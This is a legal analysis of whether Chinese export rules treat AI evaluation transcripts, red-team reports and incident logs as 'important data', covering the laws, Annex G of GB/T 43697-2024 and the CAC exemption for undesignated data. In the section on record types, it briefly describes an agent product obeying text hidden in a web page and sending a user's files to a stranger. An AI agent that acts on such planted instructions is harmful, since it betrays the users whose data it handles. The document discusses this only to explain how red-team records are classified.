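# Whether AI evaluation results and incident records count as "important data" under Chinese export rules

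## Important data, data export and three kinds of AI record

Chinese law lets most data leave the country without any official procedure. One exception is "important data", meaning data whose leak, alteration or destruction may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety. An organisation must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before sending important data abroad. The other exception is personal information, for which the rules depend mostly on how many people the data describes.

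Companies that build AI systems keep test scores and transcripts, write-ups of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and logs of failures in real use. Safety researchers in other countries are interested in these records, and a Chinese developer that shares them has to know whether they count as important data. Chinese law grades data by the harm its misuse could do, so the type of file does not settle the question. For example, a model evaluation can produce both a table of mathematics scores and a working method for breaking into a power company's software.

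### The layers of law

Chinese legal texts are ranked. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council, China's central government, issues administrative regulations under those laws, and agencies such as the CAC write departmental rules, which must stay within the limits of both. Below these are filing guides, official answers to common questions and recommended national standards, which matter in practice but are not binding in the way a law is. The duty to get approval before exporting important data developed across these ranks over about eight years.

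China's export rule for important data began in the Cybersecurity Law, which the Standing Committee adopted in November 2016 and amended in October 2025. The rule is now Article 39 (older commentary cites it as Article 37). According to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, operators of critical information infrastructure must store in China the personal information and important data they collect or generate there. Critical information infrastructure means networks and systems that the state designates because their failure would seriously harm national security or public welfare. The sectors in Article 33 include energy, transport, finance and telecommunications. An operator with a genuine business need to send such data abroad must undergo a security assessment. The law did not define important data,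 and its export rule did not apply to ordinary companies. The 2025 amendments added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring, but it does not mention exporting records.

The Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, took in everyone else. Under Article 3, in the translation by a Stanford University project, DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), data means any information record "in electronic or other form", so a printed report is as much data as a server log. Article 21 sets up the grading of data and has regions and government departments draw up catalogues of important data. Article 31 extends export control from infrastructure operators to all other data handlers. A data handler is the organisation that decides why and how data is processed, and so carries the legal duties. Breach can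 be expensive. In the Chinese text of Article 46, the fine for unlawfully exporting important data runs from 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and in serious cases from 1 million to 10 million, with possible suspension of business or loss of licences. (The English version leaves out the higher tier.)

Article 31 left the procedure to the CAC and other departments. The Personal Information Protection Law, also of 2021, widened the export rules again. According to DigiChina (2024), the CAC supplied the missing specifics only in 2022. They are in its assessment measures, the *数据出境安全评估办法* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2022), in force since 1 September of that year. Under Article 4, any data handler that provides important data abroad must apply for an assessment through the CAC's provincial office. The article sets no minimum quantity for important data, so exporting even a single file of it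 requires an application.

In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) loosened the system with its *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (the 2024 Provisions). Data handlers no longer have to apply for an assessment of data as important data unless an authority has told them it is important or publicly listed it as such, as Xinhua reported in *China issues regulations on cross-border data flows* (2024). Article 3 of the 2024 Provisions exempts data that arises in academic cooperation, international trade and some other cross-border activities, provided that it includes neither personal information nor important data. The CAC also raised the threshold for ordinary personal information. A company that runs no critical infrastructure now needs an assessment once it has exported the data of more than 1 million people since 1 January of the year, up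 from 100,000 in the 2022 rules. The threshold for sensitive personal information stayed at 10,000 people. Smaller volumes require a lighter procedure or none. Companies must still seek an assessment before exporting important data, and Mondaq, a legal publisher, notes that this applies even to those that run no critical infrastructure.

The State Council then put the rule into a higher-ranking text, its Network Data Security Management Regulations, which have been in force since 1 January 2025. Article 37 contains both the duty to pass an assessment and the exemption for data that no authority has designated as important. Article 62 contains the current definition of important data. In Sabio's translation, *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2025), it covers data that belongs to a particular field, group or region, or that is detailed and plentiful enough, if its leak, alteration,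 destruction or misuse may "directly endanger" the interests listed above. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2022) had used a looser definition in its assessment measures, which covered data that may endanger those interests, without the word "directly". The added word could matter a good deal for AI records, because many of them would do harm only if someone first built something with them.

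A developer whose test files turned out to be important data would have duties inside China even if it never exported them. Under the 2025 regulations, a handler of important data must name a person in charge of data security and send the authorities a risk assessment every year. The CAC and two ministries issued measures on these assessments in June 2026, and the measures took effect on 20 August, according to CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026).

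### Three grades of data, and state secrets

Core data is the highest grade. It covers data bearing on political security, key areas of national security or the lifelines of the economy, and Article 21 of the Data Security Law also includes important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. Core data has its own stricter system, and the 2025 regulations leave its handling to separate state rules. Important data is the next grade down, and all other data is general data.

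The CAC explained the rules for data exports in a set of answers in April 2025. According to the translation by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, the rules apply only to important data and personal information, and general data that involves neither can flow freely across borders. Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy* reports that the CAC pointed companies to Annex G of the national standard GB/T 43697-2024 for help in telling important data from general data.

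Data of any grade can contain personal information. A file that is far from being important data can still need a procedure before export because it describes a large number of people. A file can also be important data without naming anyone.

State secrets fall under a separate law, the Law on Guarding State Secrets. Article 63 of the 2025 regulations also leaves "work secrets", which are sensitive official information below the level of a state secret, to other rules. CAC clearance alone would therefore not authorise anyone to export a file with classified content. This could affect a developer that tested a model for a government body using secret test questions. Military data falls under separate rules from the Central Military Commission.

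### What counts as an export

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) defined data export in July 2022, in answers to reporters about the new assessment measures. *《数据出境安全评估办法》答记者问* describes two main forms. In the first, a data handler sends or stores abroad data that it collected or generated in its operations in China. In the second, the data stays on a server in China, but an organisation or person abroad can access it. The third and current edition of the CAC's filing guide dates from June 2025, and SESEC found its content essentially the same as the second's. The guide describes remote access more exactly, as being able to query, retrieve, download or export the data. Emailing a spreadsheet to a professor in Toronto is therefore an export. On this wording, so is giving her a login to a folder in Beijing, even if she never opens a file.

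The Ministry of Transport's draft guide to exporting car data, *汽车数据出境安全指引（2025 版）* (2025), adds another form of data export, in which an organization outside China processes the personal information of people in China. This provision is aimed at foreign companies with customers or users in China and has little bearing on a Chinese developer that passes on its own files.

The Chinese term translated as "abroad" means outside the borders of the mainland. CSET's translator explains in a note that it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as foreign countries, so a university in Hong Kong is an overseas recipient under these rules.

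Whether reading data counts as exporting it depends on where the reader is, regardless of who employs them. The CAC confirmed in October 2025 that there is no export if staff of a foreign institution read data while physically in China and do not send it abroad. Zhou's *China's Cross-Border Data Transfer* sets out the CAC's answers, and Arnold & Porter's *China Issues Further Clarifications on Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules* (2025) makes the same point. A visiting researcher could therefore read a whole incident log in a developer's Beijing office without exporting it, but flying home with a copy on her laptop would be an export.

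Tests that foreigners run abroad on a downloaded model appear to fall outside the rule. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters a model runs on, for anyone to download. When a university in another country runs such a model on its own computers, the scores and transcripts are generated there, and no data handler in China sends anything. The CAC's definition starts with data collected or generated in operations in China, and these results do not fit it. This is an inference from the wording, and no ruling on AI models confirms it. The answer is less certain when a tester abroad sends prompts to a model running on servers in Beijing, because the replies originate in China.

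Article 4 of the 2024 Provisions also lets a company bring personal information it collected abroad into China, process it there and send it out again without any of the export procedures, as long as it adds no personal information or important data from China during processing. A developer could use this exemption to analyse complaints from its users in Brazil and send the analysis back to Brazil.

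### What the three kinds of record contain

Evaluation results measure what a model can do or how safely it behaves. People usually quote the score table, which tends to list the tests, the model version and the settings. The scores are based on transcripts, each containing the question, the model's full reply, a trace of any tools it used and the mark given by a human or another model. Transcripts can be much more sensitive than scores. For example, the transcripts from a chemistry test include the model's answers, while a score of 71% reveals very little about chemistry.

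Red-team findings record deliberate attempts to make a model or product fail. The name comes from security exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker. A finding normally describes a single weakness in enough detail for an engineer to reproduce it. It gives the steps, the wording that worked, how often it worked, which versions have the problem and whether a fix exists. The weakness may be in the model, such as a phrasing that gets it to write instructions it should refuse, or in the product around the model. For example, an agent product, which takes actions such as reading email or running code for its user, might obey text that an attacker has hidden in a web page and send the user's files to a stranger. This kind of weakness is close to an ordinary software vulnerability, and Chinese cybersecurity law already has rules for those.

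Incident records are logs and reports of an AI system's failure, misuse or harm in real use. Software logs times, account identifiers, prompts, replies and errors as events happen. Staff write the report afterwards, covering the cause, the number of people affected and the remedy. Some of this material exists because Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep relevant logs for at least six months. Unlike most test data, incident records contain real users' conversations with chatbots, which often include private information.

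### A developer in Beijing and a university abroad

Take an invented company, an AI developer in Beijing that does not run critical information infrastructure. It has a joint safety project with a research group at a foreign university and wants to send the group a package with three items in it:

- (A) a table of evaluation scores, with 2,000 test transcripts;
- (B) a red-team report on a flaw in the company's agent product, which customers are using and which the company has not yet patched;
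- (C) the log of an incident that affected 12,000 users, with health details about them.

The company generated or collected all of this in its operations in China, so sending the package to the university is an export, and so is giving the university access through a shared folder. Because the company is not an infrastructure operator, it avoids the strictest rules, under which exporting personal information can require an assessment however few people are involved. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval, so it does not cover a transfer to a university.

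In this project, the exemption for academic cooperation covers only data that contains no personal information and no important data. If the transcripts in A came from scripted test questions and B names no customers, both items are exempt unless they are important data. C is not exempt, because it contains personal information. Article 22 of the 2025 regulations lists medical and health information as sensitive, and the log covers 12,000 people, which exceeds the threshold of 10,000, so it needs an assessment as it stands, whatever its grade. The developer could anonymise the log to deal with the personal information, but that would not be enough if the log were also important data.

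## How the 2024 national standard identifies important data

The developer in Beijing can send its test results and red-team report to the university without a security assessment only if neither contains important data. The most detailed official test for important data is in GB/T 43697-2024, a national standard on classifying and grading data (the 2024 standard). China's market regulator and its standards administration issued it on 15 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 October. According to Code of China's English edition, *Data security technology — Rules for data classification and grading* (2024), regulators can use the standard to write rules for their own industries, and companies can use it as a reference. It does not apply to state secrets or military data.

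Under the standard, a company classifies data by industry and business use, then grades it by the harm its misuse could do. Only the grade determines whether the data counts as important data.

### The definition

Clause 3.2 defines important data almost as the 2025 regulations do, but does not mention misuse. The data must belong to a specific field, group or region, or reach a certain precision and scale. It must also be data that could directly endanger the protected interests if leaked, altered or destroyed.

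The first condition excludes very little. *数据分类分级实践指南 2.0* (艾, 卜 and colleagues, 2024), a practice guide from the Cloud Security Alliance's Greater China branch, illustrates precision and scale with examples such as locations accurate to between 1 and 10 metres, data on 100,000 people, or a million records. These examples are not legal thresholds. The developer's 2,000 test transcripts are few by comparison, but data of any size can also meet the condition by belonging to a specific field.

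The second condition matters most, and a note to the definition limits it. Under the note, data that affects only the organisation itself or individual citizens is generally not important data, though the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. If the developer's payroll leaked, the company might lose staff and the staff might be embarrassed, but the file would normally stay in the lowest grade. The note applies according to who would be harmed, so a private company cannot rely on it merely because it owns the file.

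### Who would suffer, and how badly

Huld's *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of “Important” Data* describes the grading procedure. A company first chooses what to grade, which can be a single database field, a whole dataset or data derived from other data. It then describes that data by features such as field, region, precision, scale and depth. Next it works out who would suffer, and how badly, if someone leaked, altered or destroyed the data, or illegally obtained, used or shared it. The company uses these answers to find the grade in the following table, from CISTEC's *中国の推奨性国家標準* (2024), a Japanese translation of the standard's main clauses.

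| Who or what would suffer | Especially serious harm | Serious harm | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core data | Core data | Important data |
| The economy | Core data | Important data | General data |
| Social order | Core data | Important data | General data |
| The public interest | Core data | Important data | General data |
| Rights of organisations or individuals | General data | General data | General data |

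"General harm", the mildest of the three degrees, makes data important only if the harm is to national security. Harm to the economy, social order or the public interest has to be serious. A file whose leak would cause a modest economic disturbance is therefore general data, unless the disturbance counts as a matter of national security, in which case the file is important data and needs an assessment before export. Much of the argument about AI records is about which of these interests a leak would harm.

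The table in KPMG's *Focus on data security governance in financial industry* (2024) classifies data the same way and also divides general data into four levels. Data that could do general harm to the economy, social order or the public interest belongs to the highest level. Companies may therefore want to protect such data carefully within China, but it is still not important data.

*金融信息服务数据分类分级指南*, a draft guide for financial information services, proposes definitions for the degrees of harm. It defines general harm to national security as a threat to political, military, economic, technological or resource security, and serious harm includes a severe threat to any of these. Serious harm to the economy includes a direct effect on one or more cities, several companies in an industry or a large body of users, with serious consequences for the industry's development. A brief effect on a few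 users and companies in a small area is general harm. The draft covers one industry and does not bind AI developers, but it illustrates how much lower the national standard's threshold is for harm to national security than for harm to the economy.

According to Huld, severity in the top four rows of the table is judged by the effect on the overall interest of the country, society or an industry, and severity in the bottom row by the effect on the interest of the organisation or person concerned. A leak that bankrupts one developer would be especially serious for the developer, but it might barely affect the AI industry. Under a note to the table, harm to a large number of people or organisations may also amount to harm to the economy, social order, the public interest or national security, but the note doesn't specify how large the number must be.

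When data could cause several kinds of harm, the worst one determines its grade. The standard also requires companies to consider what data would reveal when combined. If the developer graded its 2,000 transcripts as one dataset, a single dangerous transcript could raise the grade of them all. The developer could avoid this by grading that transcript separately and leaving it out of the package. It also has to grade the score table separately, because the table is derived data.

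Grades can change over time. In the practice guide, 艾 and colleagues suggest a higher grade when data grows past a certain volume, becomes more precise or is combined with other data. They suggest a lower grade when the data has been published, masked or anonymised.

### The factors in Annex G

Clause 6.5(b) turns the table into rules. Data is important if it meets any one of seven conditions. Four come from the table, and each uses the word "directly" to describe the harm. Another covers data that is precise, large, deep or significant enough to directly affect the protected interests. A sector regulator can also identify data as important through its own assessment.

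The remaining condition is the loosest. It covers data that directly concerns a specific field, group or region connected with national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety, and it does not mention harm. The condition makes more sense as a guide to where important data is likely to be, because the definition in clause 3.2 still requires a direct danger. Read alone, the condition could cover almost any file about the electricity industry.

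Annex G is the standard's guide to identifying important data. It requires that data satisfy clause 6.5(b), then lists factors to consider. CISTEC's translation has 18 factors, from (a) to (r). Linklaters' *China*, a law firm's note of May 2024, gives the number as 17. The Chinese version in 艾 and colleagues' guide also has 17, because it leaves out (r), which covers any other data that could seriously harm the economy, social order or the public interest.

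Six of the factors could reach AI records. In English they are:

- (f) Data that bears on China's scientific and technological strength, affects its international competitiveness or relates to export-controlled items. Examples are data on major national achievements in innovation; data on the design principles, production processes or manufacturing methods of items whose export China bans or restricts; and data involving source code, chip layouts, technical plans, important parameters, experimental data or test reports.
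- (g) Data on the overall operation, development and security protection of critical information infrastructure, its core hardware and software or its supply chain management, which an attacker could use for a cyberattack on that infrastructure. Examples are data involving system configuration, system topology, emergency plans, testing and evaluation, operation and maintenance, or audit logs.
- (h) Data involving undisclosed attack methods, ways of making attack tools or information that assists attacks, which someone could use for supply chain attacks, social engineering or other cyberattacks on key targets. Examples are lists of sensitive customers such as government and defence bodies, and data involving undisclosed purchases of products and services or undisclosed major vulnerabilities.
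- (n) Data on biotechnology research, development and use; on the characteristics and genetic information of ethnic groups; on major sudden outbreaks of infectious disease and on animal and plant epidemics; on the safety of biological laboratories; on invasive species and biodiversity; or data that someone could use to make biological weapons or carry out bioterrorism. Examples are data on important biological resources and basic research on microbial drug resistance.
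- (o) Data on economic or financial activity across the country or in key fields; data that bears on industrial competitiveness; data that could cause public safety accidents or affect citizens' lives; and data that could set off group activities or affect a group's emotions and perceptions. Examples are unpublished statistics and the trade secrets of key enterprises.
- (q) Other data that may affect security in any of a long list of fields: territory, the military, the economy, culture, society, science and technology, electromagnetic space, networks, ecology, resources, nuclear matters, overseas interests, space, the polar regions, the deep sea, biology, artificial intelligence "and so on".

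Most of the other factors concern particular subjects, including natural resources, military strength, the physical security of important sites, nuclear facilities and the health of whole populations.

It is unclear whether (f) lists source code and test reports as examples only when they concern export-controlled items, or as examples in their own right. Linklaters takes the first view, describing the example as source code or important parameters "of these items". Even on the second view, code or a test report would count only if it bore on China's technological strength, its competitiveness or an item under export control, because the examples only illustrate the opening words of (f).

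Factors (g) and (h) are ambiguous because the Chinese text describes the data and then an attack it could be used for, with only a comma between the two parts. The natural reading is that both parts must be true, so an undisclosed attack method counts only if it would work against a key target. Several other factors, such as those on the environment and nuclear facilities, have an "or" at this point, which supports this reading. But (o) also joins its parts with commas, and those parts must be alternatives because hardly any file could meet all of them. The grammar therefore supports the narrower reading of (h) but doesn't settle it.

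The meaning of "key target" is also fairly open. Factor (e), on physical security, uses the same phrase, and its examples include important factories, railways and oil pipelines. The meaning of "key enterprises" in (o) is even less clear. Linklaters called that phrase vague and potentially broad when it appeared in an earlier draft, and the final text still uses it.

### How binding the standard is

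The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. CISTEC compares the status of such standards to that of guidelines, and 艾 and colleagues write that a health data standard of the same type is not legally binding.

Annex G is the only one of the 2024 standard's ten annexes labelled "normative". Anyone applying a standard must follow its normative annexes, while informative annexes offer explanation or examples. A company that says it grades its data under the 2024 standard must therefore use Annex G. The standard itself is still recommended, not compulsory.

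The standard has more influence in practice than its formal rank suggests. The foreword to *Data security technology* (Yao, Zuo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists drafting bodies that include research institutes of the police and transport ministries, the national computer emergency response centre, and companies such as Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba. *Analysis and interpretation of the national standard* (2024), by Shan and Zuo, two of the drafters, describes it as a foundation for managing data exports, security reviews and data trading. The CAC has since advised exporters to consult the standard's Annex G.

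The standard also affects companies through their industries' rules. LexBlog notes that data handlers should grade data within the framework set by their sector's authority. According to Huld, they fall back on the national standard where the sector has no recognised rules or its rules do not cover a type of data. Sector authorities also draw on the standard. For example, *农业农村数据分类分级指南*, a draft guide for agricultural data, lists it among the documents needed to apply the guide. DLA Piper's *China's free trade zone negative lists* (2026) finds that most sector standards still offer frameworks and general principles, with few criteria that a company could apply to a particular file. For a developer whose sector has only such principles, Annex G may be the most specific national text available.

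Under the 2024 Provisions, a company's duty to apply for an assessment depends on what an authority has told it or published, so having data that matches a factor does not by itself trigger that duty.

### How AI security came onto the list

Annex G began as a separate standard. Work on it started in April 2021 under the committee now called the National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee, or TC260. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China clarifies scope of “critical data” in cross-border data protection regime* (2022) reported that the committee issued a draft on 13 January 2022 and took public comments until 13 March. Freshfields' *What Chinese data is ‘important’?* described the draft as brief and non-binding.

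A revised internal draft, dated 16 March 2022, became public when one of the drafters posted it on the messaging service WeChat. Linklaters' *Key drafter reveals internal re-cut of Guideline for Identification of Critical Data* compared it with the January version. Like the final definition, the new one referred to specific fields, groups and regions, or to a certain precision and scale. Linklaters thought this would mostly limit the label to data about several companies or a whole industry. For example, the January text could arguably have covered data that supported one company's critical infrastructure, whereas the March text referred to the core business of the industries or fields in which such infrastructure operates.

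The drafter also wrote that the factors all rest on protecting national security, and that data should be judged by its impact, not by its type alone. The comment has no legal force and concerns a draft, but it is consistent with the final text, in which Annex G comes after the harm test.

Another draft followed in May 2022. In September the committee published a draft of the general grading standard, which Duan, Cai and Hu (2022) of the law firm Han Kun summarised. The topics of the annexes they describe include degrees of harm, derived data and personal information, but none of the annexes is a guide to identifying important data. A further version of the separate rules leaked in March 2023. TC260 never finished that project, and its list became Annex G of the 2024 standard.

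Linklaters found that the final list, Annex G, omits several entries that were in the leaked version. One covered data that may directly affect state sovereignty, political security, the political system or ideology. Others covered undisclosed government, intelligence, law enforcement and judicial data, and undisclosed special highways and airports. Linklaters guessed that these kinds of data might have moved up to core data or into categories such as state secrets. The grading rules partly support that guess, because they class data as core if its misuse would directly affect political security.

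The drafters also added AI security to the list. Linklaters linked this to China's first regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, and advised companies that develop or use AI to watch how the rules change. The addition strongly suggests that the drafters included AI deliberately, but it leaves unclear which AI data they had in mind.

### The argument from AI security

The best textual case for treating AI records as important data starts in Annex E, which helps companies decide what kind of interest a leak would harm. Item E.1(i) lists AI security as a national security consideration, and under the grading table, general harm to national security is enough to make data important. So a record is important data if leaking it would directly harm AI security, even mildly.

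Factor (q) strengthens the case because it also names AI and covers data that merely "may affect" its security. It is in Annex G, which is normative, so a developer cannot dismiss the argument by pointing out that Annex E is only informative.

The argument becomes broader still because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Annex G uses it for national security, food safety and the safety of biological laboratories. "AI *anquan*" can therefore include both protecting AI systems from attackers and preventing a model from giving dangerous advice. Since safety testing concerns AI *anquan* in this wider sense, the argument might seem to cover most of what safety researchers want to exchange.

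The more sensible reading of (q) is that harm in a listed field counts as harm to national security only if it is grave or broad enough to concern the security of the nation. The list includes the economy, society and culture as well as AI. If any harm connected with a listed field counted, a file that could do mild economic damage would be important data. Yet the table has a separate row for the economy, which requires serious harm, and that row would then be almost pointless. The same goes for social order. Nothing in the wording treats AI differently from the other fields on the list.

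The end of E.1(i) supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. After AI security, the item mentions data that someone could use for cyberattacks on critical information infrastructure or core technical equipment, and then the possibility of major or especially major cybersecurity and data security incidents. The punctuation allows that last phrase to apply either to the whole item or only to the part about cyberattacks. If it applies to the whole item, a leak affecting AI security would have to risk a major incident. Otherwise, AI security has no such limit.

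Clause 6.5(b) also requires the harm to be direct, but the standard does not define "directly". Annex G gives drawings of oil pipelines as an example, and a leaked drawing causes harm only if someone uses it to sabotage the pipeline. The word therefore cannot exclude every harm that depends on what someone else does with the data. More plausibly, it separates data that someone could use largely as it is, such as a working attack, from data that would be useful only after further work, such as a general finding that longer conversations make a model less reliable.

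Under the closing words of Annex G, data with one of the listed factors "may be identified" as important (in CISTEC's translation), so a match is never conclusive under that annex. Under clause 6.5(b), however, data that meets one of the clause's conditions is important. The permissive wording in Annex G therefore helps with a file that matches a factor but would do little harm, but not with a file that would directly damage national security.

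The note to clause 3.2 excludes many ordinary records from important data. If a leaked test report would only embarrass the developer or help its competitors, the harm falls on the organisation itself. A flaw that exposes a few customers' files harms those customers, and the bottom row of the table grades such data as general, however severe the harm. The exclusion is less likely to apply as a product gains users, because harm to a great many users can become harm to the public interest, or to national security if the users include government bodies or infrastructure operators.

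The argument from AI security therefore works for some AI records but not for AI records as a class. It is strongest when an outsider could use a record's contents with little further work and the damage would reach the country or a whole industry. A record of an unpatched way to take control of the AI agents that run a province's power grid would very probably meet that test, whether *anquan* means safety or security. A report that a chatbot is sometimes rude to its users would not, even if the developer's safety team wrote it.

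## Who designates important data, and what follows if no one has

A developer need not have its red-team report assessed as important data until an authority designates it as such, even if the report matches Annex G. China has no single catalogue detailed enough to settle most cases. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls the existing lists "spotty" and notes that regulators also designate some data case by case. Many companies therefore hold data that looks important but that no authority has designated, and lawyers disagree about what those companies must do.

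### How data becomes important data

Under Article 21 of the Data Security Law, a central body called the national data security work coordination mechanism coordinates government departments as they draw up catalogues of important data. Each region and department then sets a detailed catalogue for its own territory or industry.

Article 6 makes sector regulators responsible for supervising data security. Its examples of sectors, in DigiChina's translation, are industry, telecommunications, transportation, finance, natural resources, health, education and technology. AI is not among them, so it is unclear which authority would designate a developer's test records as important data. The industry and technology departments are the most likely candidates, but a health regulator might claim authority over a diagnostic chatbot's logs.

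Article 29 of the 2025 regulations requires data handlers to identify and report their important data. If an authority confirms that the data is important, it must promptly notify the handler or announce the decision publicly. According to Lusheng Law Firm's *CAC Reaffirms Identification Rules For Important Data* (2025), the authority usually first publishes its identification rules or communicates them to companies, then the company reports the data it has identified, and the authority confirms it.

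Livingston and Nunlist write in *Navigating China's new guidelines for exporting 'important data'* that a company usually conducts a self-audit before it reports. It may have to submit a spreadsheet of the categories of data it holds, the grade it has given each one and what it uses them for. The regulator then confirms the grades or asks the company to change some, without expecting to see the data itself. A developer could therefore report that it has records of unpatched weaknesses in an agent product without handing over the records.

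Local governments run a similar process. Under Article 5 of Shanghai's trial measures on its negative list, the city's internet office, data bureau and sector regulators organise companies to grade their data. The authorities then compile a catalogue of important data and file it with the office of the national coordination mechanism.

Livingston and Nunlist write that the CAC's reviewers examine the proposed export but do not reconsider whether the data is important. According to Yin and colleagues, an exporter must know that a regulator or a rule has classified its data as important before applying for export approval. A developer that is unsure about a file should therefore ask its sector or regional authority, because an application to the CAC is not designed to determine whether data is important.

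Some designations are easy to find. In February 2026, eight authorities issued guidelines on exporting car data. *China unveils new auto data transfer rules* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the guidelines identify 27 categories and 51 types of important data. The eight authorities included the industry ministry and the CAC, according to DLA Piper's *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026).

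Other rules are never made public. The CAC has acknowledged that departments may communicate them through meetings, internal documents or direct notice. Yin and colleagues report, for example, that in 2025 financial regulators privately issued guidelines on data exports to financial institutions. A developer that finds nothing on official websites therefore cannot conclude that its regulator has no rules. It also has to check its correspondence and ask whoever attended the regulator's meetings.

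A published list can also leave companies to find out elsewhere which data counts as important. The Ministry of Commerce (2025) has posted a negative list that covers personal credit reporting, but the list's entry for important data consists of whatever the industry's regulator has determined to be important, including data the regulator has published or notified companies about.

### Article 2 of the 2024 Provisions

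Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) contains the rule for undesignated data. Its first sentence, in English translation, is "Data handlers shall identify and declare important data in accordance with relevant provisions."

The word "shall" makes this a duty for all data handlers, whether or not they plan to export anything. "Declare" here means reporting the data to the responsible authority. The "relevant provisions" are rules found elsewhere, which Livingston and Nunlist take to be the grading rules that industries and localities are issuing. Article 2 itself does not specify a method, a deadline or the authority that should receive the report. The CAC added this sentence after consulting the public on a draft.

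The second sentence contains the exemption. If no relevant department or region has notified the handler that the data is important, or publicly announced it as such, the handler need not apply for a security assessment of the data as important data. Each part of the sentence limits or extends the exemption:

- Only "relevant departments or regions" can end the exemption. A warning from a law firm or from the university receiving the data would not do so.
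- Notice and public announcement are alternatives. A company whose data is on a published list cannot rely on never having received a letter.
- The exemption applies only to an assessment of the data "as important data". The Beijing developer's incident log still needs an assessment for the health details in it.

English versions of Article 2 can be confusing because they follow the Chinese in using one verb, "declare" (*shenbao*), for a different duty in each sentence. The first is to report to the authority that data is important, and the second is to apply to the CAC for permission to export. A company can have the first duty without the second.

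Under Article 13, the 2024 Provisions override the CAC's 2022 assessment measures where the two conflict. The exemption therefore limits the older rule that every export of important data needs an assessment. The State Council repeated the exemption in Article 37 of its 2025 regulations but changed the wording, and that change has become important to the disagreement among lawyers.

### What the CAC has said since

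In its April 2025 answers, the CAC pointed companies to Annex G and, in Geopolitechs' translation, "particularly noted" that data a handler has reported does not need to be assessed as important data if no authority has designated it. The CAC did not explain what a company should do if its industry had no identification rules.

On 30 May 2025, the CAC addressed what happens when no authority has designated a company's data as important. China Briefing's *Cross-Border Data Transfers Official Q&A (II)* (2025) summarises its answers. The CAC listed rules that authorities had already issued for industrial data, telecommunications, geographic information and statistics, and said other departments were still working on theirs. If a sector has no identification standards and no authority has told a company to report, the company does not break the rules by failing to identify or report important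 data, and the authorities will not penalise it. They also will not penalise it for exporting data that no authority has designated.

Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer* calls this a "safe harbor". A company does not qualify if rules have been published for its industry, even if no official has ever contacted it. It also does not qualify if a regulator has told it to start identifying its data, even if the industry's rules are unfinished. For companies that do qualify, Lusheng Law Firm reads the CAC's answer as also removing the duty to give important data extra protection inside China.

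More answers followed in October 2025, mainly on personal information and on the deadline for applying after notice. The CAC answered three more compliance questions in July 2026, and MLex's *China clarifies cross-border data rules in push for regulatory certainty* (2026) describes those answers as clarifying how existing rules should work. Such answers cannot repeal the exemption, because it is now in a State Council regulation.

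### Does silence mean free export?

The disagreement among lawyers matters most for the developer's red-team report, which describes an unpatched flaw in its agent product. The developer's engineers might read Annex G and conclude that the flaw probably counts as an undisclosed attack method usable against key targets, but no authority has designated such reports as important data.

On one reading, the developer may send the report to the university without telling anyone. The second sentence of Article 2 supports this reading because it makes the exemption depend on what the authorities have done and does not require the handler to report anything first. The reference to "relevant provisions" in the first sentence also supports it, since the developer has no provisions to follow if no authority has issued any for its industry. Ding (2025) takes this position in *One Key Take-Away from FAQ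 on Cross-Border Data Transfers*, writing that companies need not classify and report important data until their industry authority issues rules or explicitly notifies them to start.

On the other reading, the developer must report the file because it can see that the file meets Annex G. Livingston and Nunlist write that a company that simply waits for notice "is in error". They read Article 2 as describing two steps, in which a company first works with its regulator to settle which of its data is important and then applies to the CAC to export any of it. They quote an official in the Tianjin free trade zone who told companies to be "proactive" in reporting. They suggest that some companies expected to wait because regulators directly notify operators of critical information infrastructure that they have that status.

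The best textual support for this stricter reading came later, in Article 37 of the 2025 regulations. In Sabio's translation, the exemption applies when a handler "identifies and declares important data according to relevant provisions of the State" and no authority has then designated it. Taken literally, this wording excludes a handler that has declared nothing. Article 62 also supports the stricter reading because it defines important data by the harm the data could do and does not mention designation, so data can be important before any authority has designated it.

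The penalties also suggest that the duty to report important data can begin before an authority designates the data. Article 57 sets a penalty for failing to identify and report important data, separate from any penalty for unlawful export. A separate penalty would make little sense otherwise. The fine is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, rising to between 500,000 and 2 million if the company refuses to correct the failure or causes serious consequences such as a large leak. Managers and others directly responsible can be fined as well.

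Under the CAC's May 2025 answers, a company has no duty to report important data and may export if there are neither identification rules for its industry nor notice from an authority. If an authority has issued rules, the company must apply them and report the results without waiting for a letter. Livingston and Nunlist, writing before these answers, claimed that waiting is a mistake, which holds only for industries with rules. They also thought Article 2 was meant to spare companies from penalties until they had identified their important data.

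| Position of the authorities | Must the company identify and report? | Does export need an assessment of the data as important data? |
|---|---|---|
| No identification rules for the sector and no notice to the company | No | No |
| Identification rules or an instruction to report, but no designation of the data | Yes | No |
| Notice that the data is important, or a public announcement covering it | Yes, under the applicable rules | Yes |

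Annex G is better understood as a method that companies use once they have a duty to report, or voluntarily before then, than as a set of identification rules that has covered every industry since the 2024 standard took effect. The CAC directed companies to Annex G on 9 April 2025, and seven weeks later it still offered protection to companies in sectors without identification standards. That protection would have covered nobody if Annex G were enough to start the duty to report.

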